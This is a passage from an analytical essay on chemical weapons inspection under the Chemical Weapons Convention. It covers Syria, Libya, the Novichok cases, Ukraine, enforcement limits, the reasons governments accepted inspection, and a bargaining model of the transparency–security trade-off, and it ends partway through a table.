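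Syria declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients that its forces would have mixed shortly before use. Other governments took most of the chemicals abroad because of the civil war. Uzumcu (2024), the OPCW's Director-General at the time, recalls that the UN wanted to lead the mission and that he thought the OPCW should. The two organisations ran it jointly, and more than thirty countries paid into a trust fund. Danish and Norwegian ships collected the chemicals from the port of Latakia, and the last load left on 23 June 2014. Specialists aboard an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest.

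By then the OPCW doubted the declaration. In April 2014 it had set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which questioned Syrian officials and scientists and took samples. Some samples from a military research centre contained traces of nerve agent ingredients that Syria had not declared there. Syria also said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs to conventional ones before joining, but could not prove it. In 2020 the team concluded that Syria had produced nerve agents, or loaded them into weapons, at a plant it had declared as never used. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, which held up formal consultations for more than two years.

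The Secretariat eventually listed 26 unresolved issues and had settled seven of them by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agent and munitions that Syria might not have declared. For twelve years the Secretariat regularly told members that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. Inspectors had good reason to suspect a hidden stock, but could not find it while Assad's officials controlled where they went.

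### Finding out who used chemical weapons

Attacks inside Syria gave investigators evidence that Assad's government could not fully control. From 2014 an OPCW Fact-Finding Mission interviewed witnesses, studied medical records and analysed samples. It could conclude that someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to say who. The Security Council gave that task to a joint OPCW-UN team in 2015. After that team lost its mandate in 2017, the OPCW created its own Investigation and Identification Team. The two teams blamed the following parties:

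| Attack | Chemical | Party blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin and Qmenas, March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea, August and September 2015 | Mustard | Islamic State |
| Umm Hawsh, September 2016 | Mustard | Islamic State |
| Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin (twice) and chlorine | Syrian government |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |
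| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government |

The 2014 inspections helped solve the case of the Khan Shaykhun sarin attack, which killed about 90 people. Syria made sarin from a compound called DF, and the OPCW had samples of the DF that Syria had handed over. Impurities in those samples matched impurities in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. The Syrian government therefore had to explain how someone else could have obtained its DF or copied its recipe closely enough to produce the same impurities.

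Assad's government said it had given up all its chemical weapons and that its enemies had staged the attacks. Russia objected that investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, where fighting made travel unsafe, and had relied on samples that other people collected. This was a fair criticism of the method, but the samples that Syria itself gave the OPCW from the site contained sarin with the same impurities.

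The Douma investigation caused a dispute inside the OPCW. Leaked papers showed that a former inspector doubted whether the chlorine cylinders there had fallen from aircraft, and another accused the organisation of suppressing dissent. Russia and Syria cited both men. The OPCW replied that neither had seen all the evidence. Its identification team later tested the theory that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. In 2023 the team rejected that theory and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them, killing 43 people.

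### What came to light after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, opened the old chemical weapons programme to the OPCW. Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now had information pointing to more than 100 others, and its teams visited over 20 places between March 2025 and May 2026. Buried barrels at one site contained chemical warfare agent. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from another site, near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

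The largest discovery came in May 2026, when a team visiting undeclared sites in central Syria and near the coast found dozens of bombs and rockets, chemicals, and thousands of pages of documents. The UN's senior disarmament official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that Syrian authorities have arrested 18 suspects.

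The discovery makes Assad's denials much harder to believe. But Russia's representative told the Security Council that the OPCW had long since compromised itself and was rushing to assign blame, and called for a depoliticised check of the findings.

Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and destroyed them in August while OPCW staff watched. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. In early November a team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reports that Syria has since announced that it also destroyed a first chemical missile. Both writers work for SANA, the Syrian state news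 agency.

The Secretariat is now trying to compile a full inventory of the old programme, but even a cooperative government may be unable to supply one. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect a completely accurate declaration and partly blames Israeli air strikes. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical sites to keep the weapons from extremists, and the strikes may have destroyed evidence too. War in the region also forced OPCW staff to leave Syria in March 2026. The work depends on voluntary contributions, and in May the OPCW estimated that it still needed €12.5 million for 2027.

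### Libya's second declaration

Libya had deceived inspectors in much the same way. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, and Libya joined the Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, all in bulk containers, and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Western governments held up its cooperation as a model for other states.

Rebels killed Gaddafi in October 2011. Within weeks, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that the weapons included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Gaddafi had declared mustard agent and empty bombs but had hidden the weapons that were ready to fire. Libya destroyed them by early 2014 with American and German help.

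Inspectors had a long list of open questions about Syria before its government fell. By contrast, they visited Libya for seven years without publicly reporting that anything was missing. The mustard in the hidden shells amounted to only a small fraction of what Libya had declared, so a material balance could easily have missed it.

### Russia and the Novichok agents

Russia's declaration of about 40,000 tonnes covered sarin, VX-type agents, mustard and other older weapons, but no Novichok agents. Other governments already had reason to ask about Novichoks, because in 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed in a Moscow newspaper that the programme had developed a new class of nerve agents. Russia prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case.

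Mirzayanov published formulas for the agents in a 2008 book. According to a leaked cable, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book with other delegations, presumably to keep the formulas from spreading. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Members must declare all chemical weapons, including those not on the Schedules, and any laboratories built mainly to develop them. But inspectors counting sarin shells at a declared depot could not have known that a country had left a laboratory elsewhere out of its declaration.

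After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, Britain invited an OPCW team, which took its own samples from the victims and the surroundings. OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison and found it very pure, but their results did not show who had made it. Britain relied on intelligence and police work to blame Russia, and charged men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the poison. A public inquiry into her death concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the Salisbury attack.

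Russia denied any part in it and said that it had never had a programme called Novichok. It said Western laboratories could make the agents too, and complained that Britain had demanded an answer within about a day, when the Convention's consultation procedure allows ten days. Russia was right that others could make them. Mirzayanov's formulas were in print, and the Czech president said in 2018 that his country had produced a small amount for testing. So the chemistry alone could not identify the culprit, but Russia's argument does not address the evidence against the suspects.

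In response, the members amended the Schedules for the first time, adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that was closely related to two of the new entries but was not in the Schedules. Using it was still illegal under the general purpose criterion.

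Russia said that its own doctors had found no poison and that Germany, where Navalny was treated, was withholding evidence. It asked the OPCW to send experts, but Russia and the OPCW could not agree on terms, so the visit never took place. In *96th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government called the poisoning appalling and thanked the Director-General for publishing the correspondence.

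### Allegations from the war in Ukraine

Ukraine has accused Russian forces of thousands of chemical attacks since the full-scale invasion of 2022, mostly with tear gas that drives soldiers out of trenches. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that is listed in Schedule 3 of the convention. In July 2025 the Dutch government said at least three deaths were directly linked to chemical weapons.

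At Ukraine's request, the OPCW sent experts to examine evidence from the front. The experts did not go to the trenches, which were under fire. Ukrainian personnel collected a grenade and soil from the scene of an attack in September 2024, and the experts checked the paperwork showing who had handled the items. Two OPCW-designated laboratories, working separately, then found the tear gas CS. In February 2025, the OPCW reported finding CS again in samples from three incidents in October 2024.

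The Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, so finding the tear gas CS in a front-line trench is strong evidence that someone broke the treaty. It does not show who threw the grenade, and the experts had no mandate to decide. Ukraine can point out that the samples came from its own positions, but Russia can reply that Ukraine collected them. These two sets of results also did not confirm the American allegation about chloropicrin.

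Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026) reported in November that Moscow expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027 to investigate its allegations. Such a visit would give the OPCW a chance to test both sides' claims, though samples gathered by one of the combatants would pose the same difficulty.

### Enforcement and the veto

Article XII lets the Conference suspend some of the rights of a member that ignores the Executive Council's request to correct a violation. If a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can also recommend collective measures such as sanctions, but it cannot oblige governments to adopt them. It cannot expel a member either, and expulsion would in any case free the offender from inspection.

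Syria is the only country whose rights the OPCW has suspended. In July 2020, three months after the identification team blamed Syria for the Ltamenah attacks, the Council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, reveal where it had prepared the ones used in the attacks and resolve the open questions about its earlier declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

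Suspending Syria's rights was a mild penalty for using nerve agent on civilians, and it came four years after the attacks. Assad never completed the three measures, and his successors had not done so by May 2026. The Council still restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes this as a reward for cooperation. The decision was sensible because the new government was opening hidden sites, but it meant dropping the original condition.

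Stronger penalties depend on the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. In Resolution 2118 the Council said it would impose measures if Syria broke its promises, but each measure needed a new vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chlorine attacks. Later that year, after the joint team had blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed proposals to extend the team's mandate, and the team disbanded.

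Russia had no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this usurped the Security Council's role, and members still disagreed in November 2025 about the OPCW's part in naming perpetrators, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The vote allowed investigations to go ahead despite Russia's veto in the Security Council, but the Conference could not bypass that veto to impose compulsory sanctions.

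Member states have voted against Russia in elections but have not suspended its rights. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Estonia and Poland took the Eastern European seats. According to Sputnik, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with shared military interests would now hold more than a third of the Council. That would matter because any 14 members can block a substantive decision, though they cannot pass one alone. Russia keeps its vote in the Conference and all its duties under the treaty.

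Governments can also act without UN approval. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning, and the European Union created a system of sanctions for people involved in chemical attacks. The strength of these measures depends on which countries join in.

### Did inspection limit the cheating?

Libya and Syria are the only possessor states in which rebels overthrew the government after it had declared its weapons. In both countries, the change of government revealed hidden weapons that years of inspection had not found. Two dictatorships are a poor guide to the other six possessors, but these cases are a reason not to treat a completed destruction programme as proof that a state has disarmed.

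Syria did lose 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and its declared production plants, and no later attack there killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. After 2013 government forces mostly used chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin. Inspection was not the only reason. Without the threat of American air strikes Syria might never have declared anything, and the course of the war also affected which weapons Assad needed. But he could not have used the 1,300 tonnes once they had left the country. How much he kept is still uncertain, and if the inventory uncovers hundreds of tonnes, the case that inspection limited the killing will be much weaker.

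Inspection does little against poisoners, who need only a few grams of agent. The Novichok case would be stronger evidence against the inspection system if Russia had kept an arsenal of these agents for its army, but nobody has publicly shown that it did.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and had plants that could make anthrax by the tonne. No hidden chemical programme discovered since 1997 comes close to that size. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was richer and more closed than Libya or Syria, and a large chemical programme could still be undiscovered. The evidence so far suggests that inspections made it harder to keep an arsenal big enough for a war between armies, but that a determined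 government could still hide enough to kill civilians.

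## Why did governments accept inspection of chemical weapons?

Governments accepted the inspections knowing that inspectors would miss some violations. In June 1994, CIA director James Woolsey testified that American intelligence could not be highly confident of detecting violations, especially small ones, as Jesse Helms later reminded the Senate. Woolsey still supported the treaty. He thought it better to argue with other governments about their data than to have no treaty, according to the Deseret News' *Top Spies, Soldiers Want Chemical Arms Ban OK'd*.

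Governments agreed to give up chemical weapons and to let international inspectors check that they had. A state can destroy its arsenal without showing anyone, so a reason for giving up the weapons is not always a reason for admitting inspectors. Some of the usual explanations account for the disarmament much better than for the inspections.

### What the weapons were worth to an army

Gas is a bulky weapon. Burck gives a rate of about a tonne of agent per square kilometre, so an army would need about 100 tonnes, or 20,000 mustard shells, to attack an area 20 kilometres long and five deep. Wind can carry the agent away from the target or back onto the troops who fired it. In Thakur and Haru's book, Ramesh Thakur adds that chemical weapons are hard to store and transport and have never decided the outcome of a war.

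A trained army can also protect itself from chemical weapons. A mask filters the air, and a suit lined with charcoal keeps droplets off the skin. Soldiers who put them on in time usually survive, although they tire and overheat quickly. The attacker's own troops need the same equipment to cross the contaminated ground. *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald's essay on why armies have so rarely used chemical or nuclear weapons, describes gas as the modern offensive weapon that is easiest to defend against. Gas does the most harm to people without masks, such as villagers and poorly equipped infantry.

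By the 1990s American commanders thought they could do without chemical weapons. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the Senate in April 1997 that the United States did not need them to deter or respond to an attack. His predecessor, Colin Powell, said that the treaty would not affect any Pentagon programme, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997). The Los Angeles Times' *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact* reported that the Pentagon had concluded that conventional firepower, backed by nuclear weapons if necessary, was enough of a deterrent.

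These men were asking senators to ratify the treaty, so they had a motive to play down what the country was losing. William Cohen, the defence secretary, is the most persuasive witness because he had changed his mind. In the 1980s he led the campaign in Congress to build binary weapons, which he thought would deter a Soviet chemical attack in Europe. In 1997 he wrote that the Cold War was over and that the threat of overwhelming force would deter regional aggressors.

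Helms counted more than 50 generals, admirals and former officials who opposed the treaty, but few of their arguments depended on American chemical weapons being useful. Dick Cheney, defence secretary during the Gulf War, objected in a letter to the committee that other countries would cheat and nobody would punish them, but he did not claim that American forces needed chemical weapons. The Heritage Foundation came closer to that claim, arguing that only protective equipment and the threat of chemical retaliation could remove the danger to American troops.

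The Gulf War seemed to support Cohen's view. The Bush administration warned Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand vengeance for a chemical attack, and Iraq did not use its gas against the coalition. But the United States still owned a chemical arsenal, so the war does not prove that other American weapons were enough to deter him.

Price and Tannenwald point out that military planners have judged gas useful on many occasions, and they reject the idea that states ban only useless weapons. Iraq used gas in the 1980s to stop massed Iranian infantry. The value of gas seems to depend on the enemy's equipment and on what else an army has. Lena Trabucco argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because gas was useful to several armies but was not central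 to any of the strongest.

The eight possessor states fit this view, since none that relied on chemical weapons as its main deterrent freely gave up a large arsenal. The United States and Russia had nuclear weapons when they joined, and India tested its own a year after declaring its chemical stockpile. South Korea, widely understood to be the unnamed possessor, had American nuclear protection. Albania had neither, but it held only about 16 tonnes of agent. Of the other three, Libya joined after years of sanctions, Iraq after the American-led invasion of 2003, and Syria under the threat of air strikes.

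### The American destruction law of 1985

The United States decided to destroy most of its stockpile long before it agreed to a treaty. In the *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1986* (1985), Congress ordered the defence secretary to destroy all the lethal chemical weapons that the country held on 8 November 1985, the day the act became law. An American government web page, *Chemical Weapons Elimination*, describes these weapons, produced up to 1968, as obsolete and deteriorating with age. Congress also required the Pentagon to estimate how much longer it could store them safely.

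Because of the law, the United States gave up little by joining the treaty. Woolsey and Shalikashvili told senators in 1994 that the country would destroy its weapons whether or not it joined, so it could only gain from a treaty that made others do the same. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, told the Senate in 1997 that the treaty was "about other people's weapons, not our own".

The United States was replacing its old chemical arsenal with a smaller modern one rather than giving up chemical weapons. The 1985 law covered only the weapons that existed that November, and the United States began producing binary shells two years later. Until 1991 it also wanted to keep about 2 per cent of its stock after a treaty took effect. The condition of the old shells cannot explain why it gave up that demand.

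The United States accepted inspection because it wanted the same access to other countries' arsenals, and the access it gave in return exposed mostly weapons it was already discarding. The wish to get rid of leaking shells does not explain the decision, because the Army had begun burning its chemical weapons before there was a treaty. Russia had another reason to accept inspection, since it expected membership in the convention to attract foreign money for destroying its weapons.

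### The taboo against gas

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, is the best-known advocate of a moral explanation. He argues that gas became taboo over the twentieth century, so using it marked a government as uncivilised, even though shells and bombs can kill just as cruelly.

Price and Tannenwald think the taboo against chemical weapons owed much to luck. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such shells, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Both sides used gas in the First World War anyway. Afterwards the chemical industry and the armed forces' gas departments exaggerated the danger of gas, the industry to win protective tariffs and the departments to avoid closure. The campaign backfired, because it frightened the public so much that it revived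 the demand for a ban.

At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on using gas in war, although a committee of experts had recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The delegates believed they were only repeating the Hague rule. Their treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

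On this account, the stigma helps explain why armies did not use gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, since many officers disliked it and had prepared for it poorly. Price and Tannenwald's best example is the Pacific, where American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, even though it would have been very effective and they did not have to fear retaliation.

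Governments have also changed how they defend the use of gas. During the Senate's debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that blinding an enemy for an hour was kinder than using bayonets and shrapnel. In the 1980s, Iraq instead denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then claimed a right to defend its territory. Both sides in Syria likewise denied responsibility for the Ghouta attack (Price 2013, *Taboo or Not Taboo*).

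Critics think fear explains more than morality does. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told the Senate that Germany did not use gas in the Second World War because it expected devastating Allied retaliation. He also recalled that Western governments ignored Iraq's gassing of Iranian troops because they saw Iraq as protection against Iran. At an international meeting in Paris in January 1989, most participants were reluctant even to name Iraq. Amoretta Hoeber, a former Army official, asked at a 1994 hearing why a norm too weak to make governments punish the use of gas would make them punish its possession.

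The taboo is also hard to test, because it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against it if the events in Syria do not. According to commentators cited in E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, the taboo has survived even though the air strikes threatened after Ghouta never came, prosecutions looked unlikely, and the attacks continued.

Even if Price is right about the use of gas, his account doesn't explain well why governments accepted inspection, because governments that condemned gas kept tens of thousands of tonnes of it for more than 60 years after the Geneva Protocol. But the taboo may have worked indirectly, by discouraging armies from making gas an ordinary part of their plans. In that case, the taboo partly caused the weapons' low military value in 1990, and the two explanations are compatible.

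Some people also supported the treaty to protect the taboo against chemical weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, told the Senate in 1994 that almost any country could acquire chemical or biological weapons, and that the main barrier was general abhorrence of them rather than cost or difficulty. He argued that a rich country had a strong interest in keeping cheap weapons of mass destruction disreputable.

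### Iraq and the end of the Cold War

In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing as many as 5,000 people. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), Iraq's chemical attacks provoked a sharper response from Congress than any earlier allegation against another country. Congress passed a bill imposing sanctions on countries that used chemical weapons and on companies that helped certain countries make them. Bush vetoed it in 1990 because it did not let the president waive the sanctions, but Congress passed it again and it became law. Helms, one of the two senators the bill was named after, later became the treaty's chief opponent, which shows that abhorrence of gas did not automatically lead to support for inspection.

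Iraq also changed how the United States judged the value of its own chemical weapons. An American arsenal could plausibly deter the Soviet army, which had its own huge stock of gas. But the United States expected to defeat a smaller country without gas, and the main danger was that the enemy would have some. The committee reports that the possibility of a chemical attack on American troops in the Gulf apparently changed the Bush administration's thinking. The administration decided that a ban was worth more than the ability to retaliate in kind, even if some countries kept their weapons.

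These events came too late to explain the Soviet decision. The Soviet Union accepted challenge inspection in August 1987, seven months before Halabja, more than two years before the Berlin Wall opened and more than three years before the Gulf War. Gorbachev's wish for better relations and lower military spending is a more plausible cause. American agencies remained reluctant to accept inspectors even as the Cold War ended. In July 1991, with the Soviet Union close to collapse, the United States was asking for weaker inspections than it had proposed in 1984.

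The events did make the negotiations more urgent. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (1993), which advised Congress on technology, negotiators in Geneva believed after the Gulf War that they had only a limited time to finish the convention before governments lost interest.

### What the chemical industry wanted

American chemical companies had more to lose from inspections than the Army did, because they still made money from their recipes, while the Army's old rockets were due to be destroyed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the companies mainly worried about theft of trade secrets, since some inspectors would come from countries that competed with the United States. It judged that companies could manage this risk by covering sensitive equipment and agreeing on rules for each plant in advance. Industrial spies also had many other ways to get the same information.

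The companies also helped to write the rules. Fred Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate in April 1997 that his industry had worked on the treaty for about 20 years, and had helped to develop the procedures for inspections and record-keeping and then tested them repeatedly. According to Standfield, industry's concerns shaped the Convention's annex on confidential information and its use of managed access.

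Most companies had light duties. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 American plants to file declarations, more than nine in ten of them on a short form that did not list their products. It expected inspectors to make routine visits to about 40 commercial plants a year. Oil refineries, breweries and plastics makers were among the businesses exempt from declaring.

Smaller firms were less enthusiastic. Kevin Kearns, whose business council had about 1,000 member companies, complained that small companies, unlike large corporations, could not afford the paperwork. Wayne Spears, who employed 1,100 people making plastic pipe fittings, told the same hearing that he would not go ahead with a planned expansion while the treaty's effects were uncertain. He did not want an inspector to see how his factory worked.

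The Senate approved the Convention with only seven votes more than it needed, so the large companies' support may have been decisive in 1997. But that support doesn't explain why armed forces opened their depots to inspectors, since the Soviet Union had accepted inspection ten years earlier and had no private chemical industry to consult.

### Equal duties and penalties for staying out

Thakur argues that equal treatment encouraged states to join. The timing of the negotiations gives this argument some support. The talks slowed while many governments objected to letting the United States and the Soviet Union keep 500 tonnes of agent each for at least eight more years, and negotiators finished the treaty 16 months after Bush gave up that plan. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee attributes the slowdown to arguments about verification as well, and the Cold War ended in the same period,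 so the treaty's completion cannot be credited to equal treatment alone.

The Convention also puts pressure on countries to join by restricting chemical trade with those that don't. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they have not been allowed to sell them Schedule 2 chemicals either. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if its government certifies how they will be used. These rules put pressure even on the United States, the world's largest economy. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department warned senators that America's own allies would have to restrict trade with American companies if the United States did not ratify. Countries with little chemical industry had less trade to lose.

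Neither fairness nor trade has persuaded the four remaining states to join the convention. Egypt still objects to Israel's nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald describe how Western countries condemned chemical arsenals as "weapons of mass destruction", and Arab governments then used the same phrase to condemn those countries' own nuclear weapons. North Korea has outdated conventional forces and, by South Korean estimates, between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical agent. It has kept its chemical weapons since first testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, so having nuclear weapons does not by itself make a government willing to give up chemical ones.

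Israel is the hardest case to explain if governments decide whether to join the treaty based on the military value of chemical weapons. It has the strongest air force in its region and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so it has little need for chemical ones, yet it has not ratified the treaty it signed in 1993. It may be withholding ratification as a bargaining position, or it may fear that a hostile neighbour would demand an inspection near its nuclear sites. South Sudan has been independent only since 2011 and has no known arsenal, so its failure to join probably has little to do with strategy.

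### Biological and nuclear weapons as tests

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, even though it had several of the features that supposedly made chemical inspection acceptable. Its rules were the same for every member, people found germ warfare at least as repugnant as gas, and President Richard Nixon had renounced the American biological arsenal in 1969. The United States saw little military use in biological weapons, so it had less reason to insist on checks. The Soviet Union's secret programme suggests that its leaders did see a military use for them.

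By the 1990s other governments knew about that programme, and in 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would be unlikely to catch cheats and could expose defence and business secrets. A laboratory for biological weapons can be small and look like a vaccine plant, whereas a chemical arsenal of military size runs to hundreds of tonnes. American drug companies had also objected to routine visits. But the same administration abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that year, so a general dislike of such agreements may have mattered as much as the difficulty of inspection.

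Nuclear weapons are a test of the moral explanation. Price and Tannenwald think the taboo against using them is probably stronger and more widespread than the one against gas. The end of the Cold War also made nuclear war seem less likely. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states still kept their weapons, because they considered them essential to their security.

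| | Chemical, 1992 | Biological, 1972 | Biological, 2001 | Nuclear, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the main powers do without the weapon? | Yes, in Washington's view | Washington thought so, Moscow did not | Yes, in Washington's view | No |
| Did they fear other states' weapons? | Yes | Washington feared them little | Yes | Yes |
| Was there a strong taboo against use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
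| Did all members have the same duties? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did American industry support inspection? | Large firms did | It had little part in the talks | Drug companies resisted routine visits | Not a major issue for arsenals |
| Result | Ban with inspectors | Ban without inspectors | No inspectors added | Five states kept their weapons |

The nuclear case also shows that a state may admit inspectors to weapons it values. The START treaty of 1991 gave American and Soviet officers the right to count the warheads on missiles the other country was keeping, to check agreed limits rather than abolition. Low military value therefore looks necessary for a ban, but not for every kind of inspection.

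### Which reasons were necessary?

The best explanation is that the main powers could do without their own chemical weapons and feared those of others. They would probably have kept their chemical weapons if they had valued them as highly as their nuclear weapons. Without the fear of other arsenals, they might have settled for a ban without inspectors, as they did for biological weapons in 1972. The failure of the biological weapons protocol suggests that governments must also expect inspectors to find a violation large enough to matter without learning too much else.

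The other factors seem to have helped without being necessary. The 1985 law reduced what Washington had to give up, and Iraq's attacks gave the negotiators a reason to hurry. American industry's support helped win votes in the Senate. Equal duties were probably essential for reaching 193 members, but Washington and Moscow had agreed to inspect each other's arsenals while they still meant to keep a privilege for themselves. The taboo is the hardest factor to classify because it may be one reason armies came to value gas so little.

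This ranking is tentative because there are only three kinds of weapon to compare and at least six explanations, so more than one combination of explanations fits the facts. In the chemical case, most of the changes also came within about five years and affected one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. If Moscow had had a different government, or if there had been no war in the Gulf, there might have been a different treaty or none.

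Far less is known about what Soviet generals thought than about the views of American officials, who had to defend the treaty in public hearings. Soviet chemists were still developing Novichok agents while Soviet diplomats were offering inspections, which suggests that part of the government still considered chemical weapons worth having. If the generals shared that view, then Gorbachev accepted inspectors for political reasons and against military advice, and the low value of the weapons explains the American decision better than the Soviet one.

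## When does inspecting a weapon reveal too many other secrets?

An inspector who enters an army depot to look for nerve gas may also notice how few of its tanks work, where the guards stand and which bunkers are empty. A rival could use that knowledge in a war. An inspection therefore has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that it helps an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

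Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why even an honest state may refuse to let a rival inspect its weapons. The usual explanation for the lack of arms control is that each side fears the other will cheat, but they find this incomplete because a state could end its rival's fear by allowing inspection.

### The model

Country A and Country B bargain over how to divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. B can try to build a new weapon, and A wants to stop it. Each round has four steps:

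1. A attacks B or offers it a share. "Attack" stands for any costly response, including sanctions and an arms race.
2. B decides whether to let inspectors in, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs something and may fail.
4. A may receive evidence of the attempt. Spies and satellites give it some chance of this, and inspectors improve the chance.

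In an arms control deal, state B agrees not to arm, and its rival, state A, gives it a larger share of whatever they are disputing. Inspections make it easier for A to detect cheating, but what inspectors learn may also improve A's prospects in a war. The deal therefore works only if inspections reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal.

The transparency test is about secret cheating. In simplified notation, with all values measured from the next round, B will comply if

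[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p(W − V) − c

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and d is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which A can use to reward B. W is what B can expect once armed, V is what B gets if A punishes it, and c is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it stands to gain.

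A deal passes the security test if neither side would gain by openly breaking it. B could expel the inspectors and then try to arm, so the deal must give B at least as much as it would get by doing that. The rest must be worth at least as much to A as attacking B with the help of what the inspectors have learned.

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests work. The prize is worth 100 points. Without a deal, the two countries fight, which gives A 65 points and B 30, and wastes 5. B loses 1.1 points by trying to arm, and the attempt works one time in ten. If it works, B can expect 70 points.

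Cheating gives B a one-in-ten chance of gaining 40 points, which is worth 2.9 points after subtracting the cost. If spies and satellites catch 20 per cent of failed attempts, B's expected loss from cheating is 5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 1.4 points, so B would cheat. A would need to catch about 53 per cent of failed attempts to deter B.

Inspectors could raise the detection rate, but the security test limits what they may reveal. If B expelled them and tried to arm, it could expect 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 − 1.1, or 32.9 points. A deal must give B at least that much, so A can get no more than 67.1. If the inspectors' knowledge would let A expect more than 67.1 points from a war, A will attack. The table assumes that B loses one point for every point A gains in war from inspection.

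| Arrangement | Failed attempts A detects | Detection needed | A's expected points from war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 20% | 53% | 65 | No deal: B would cheat |
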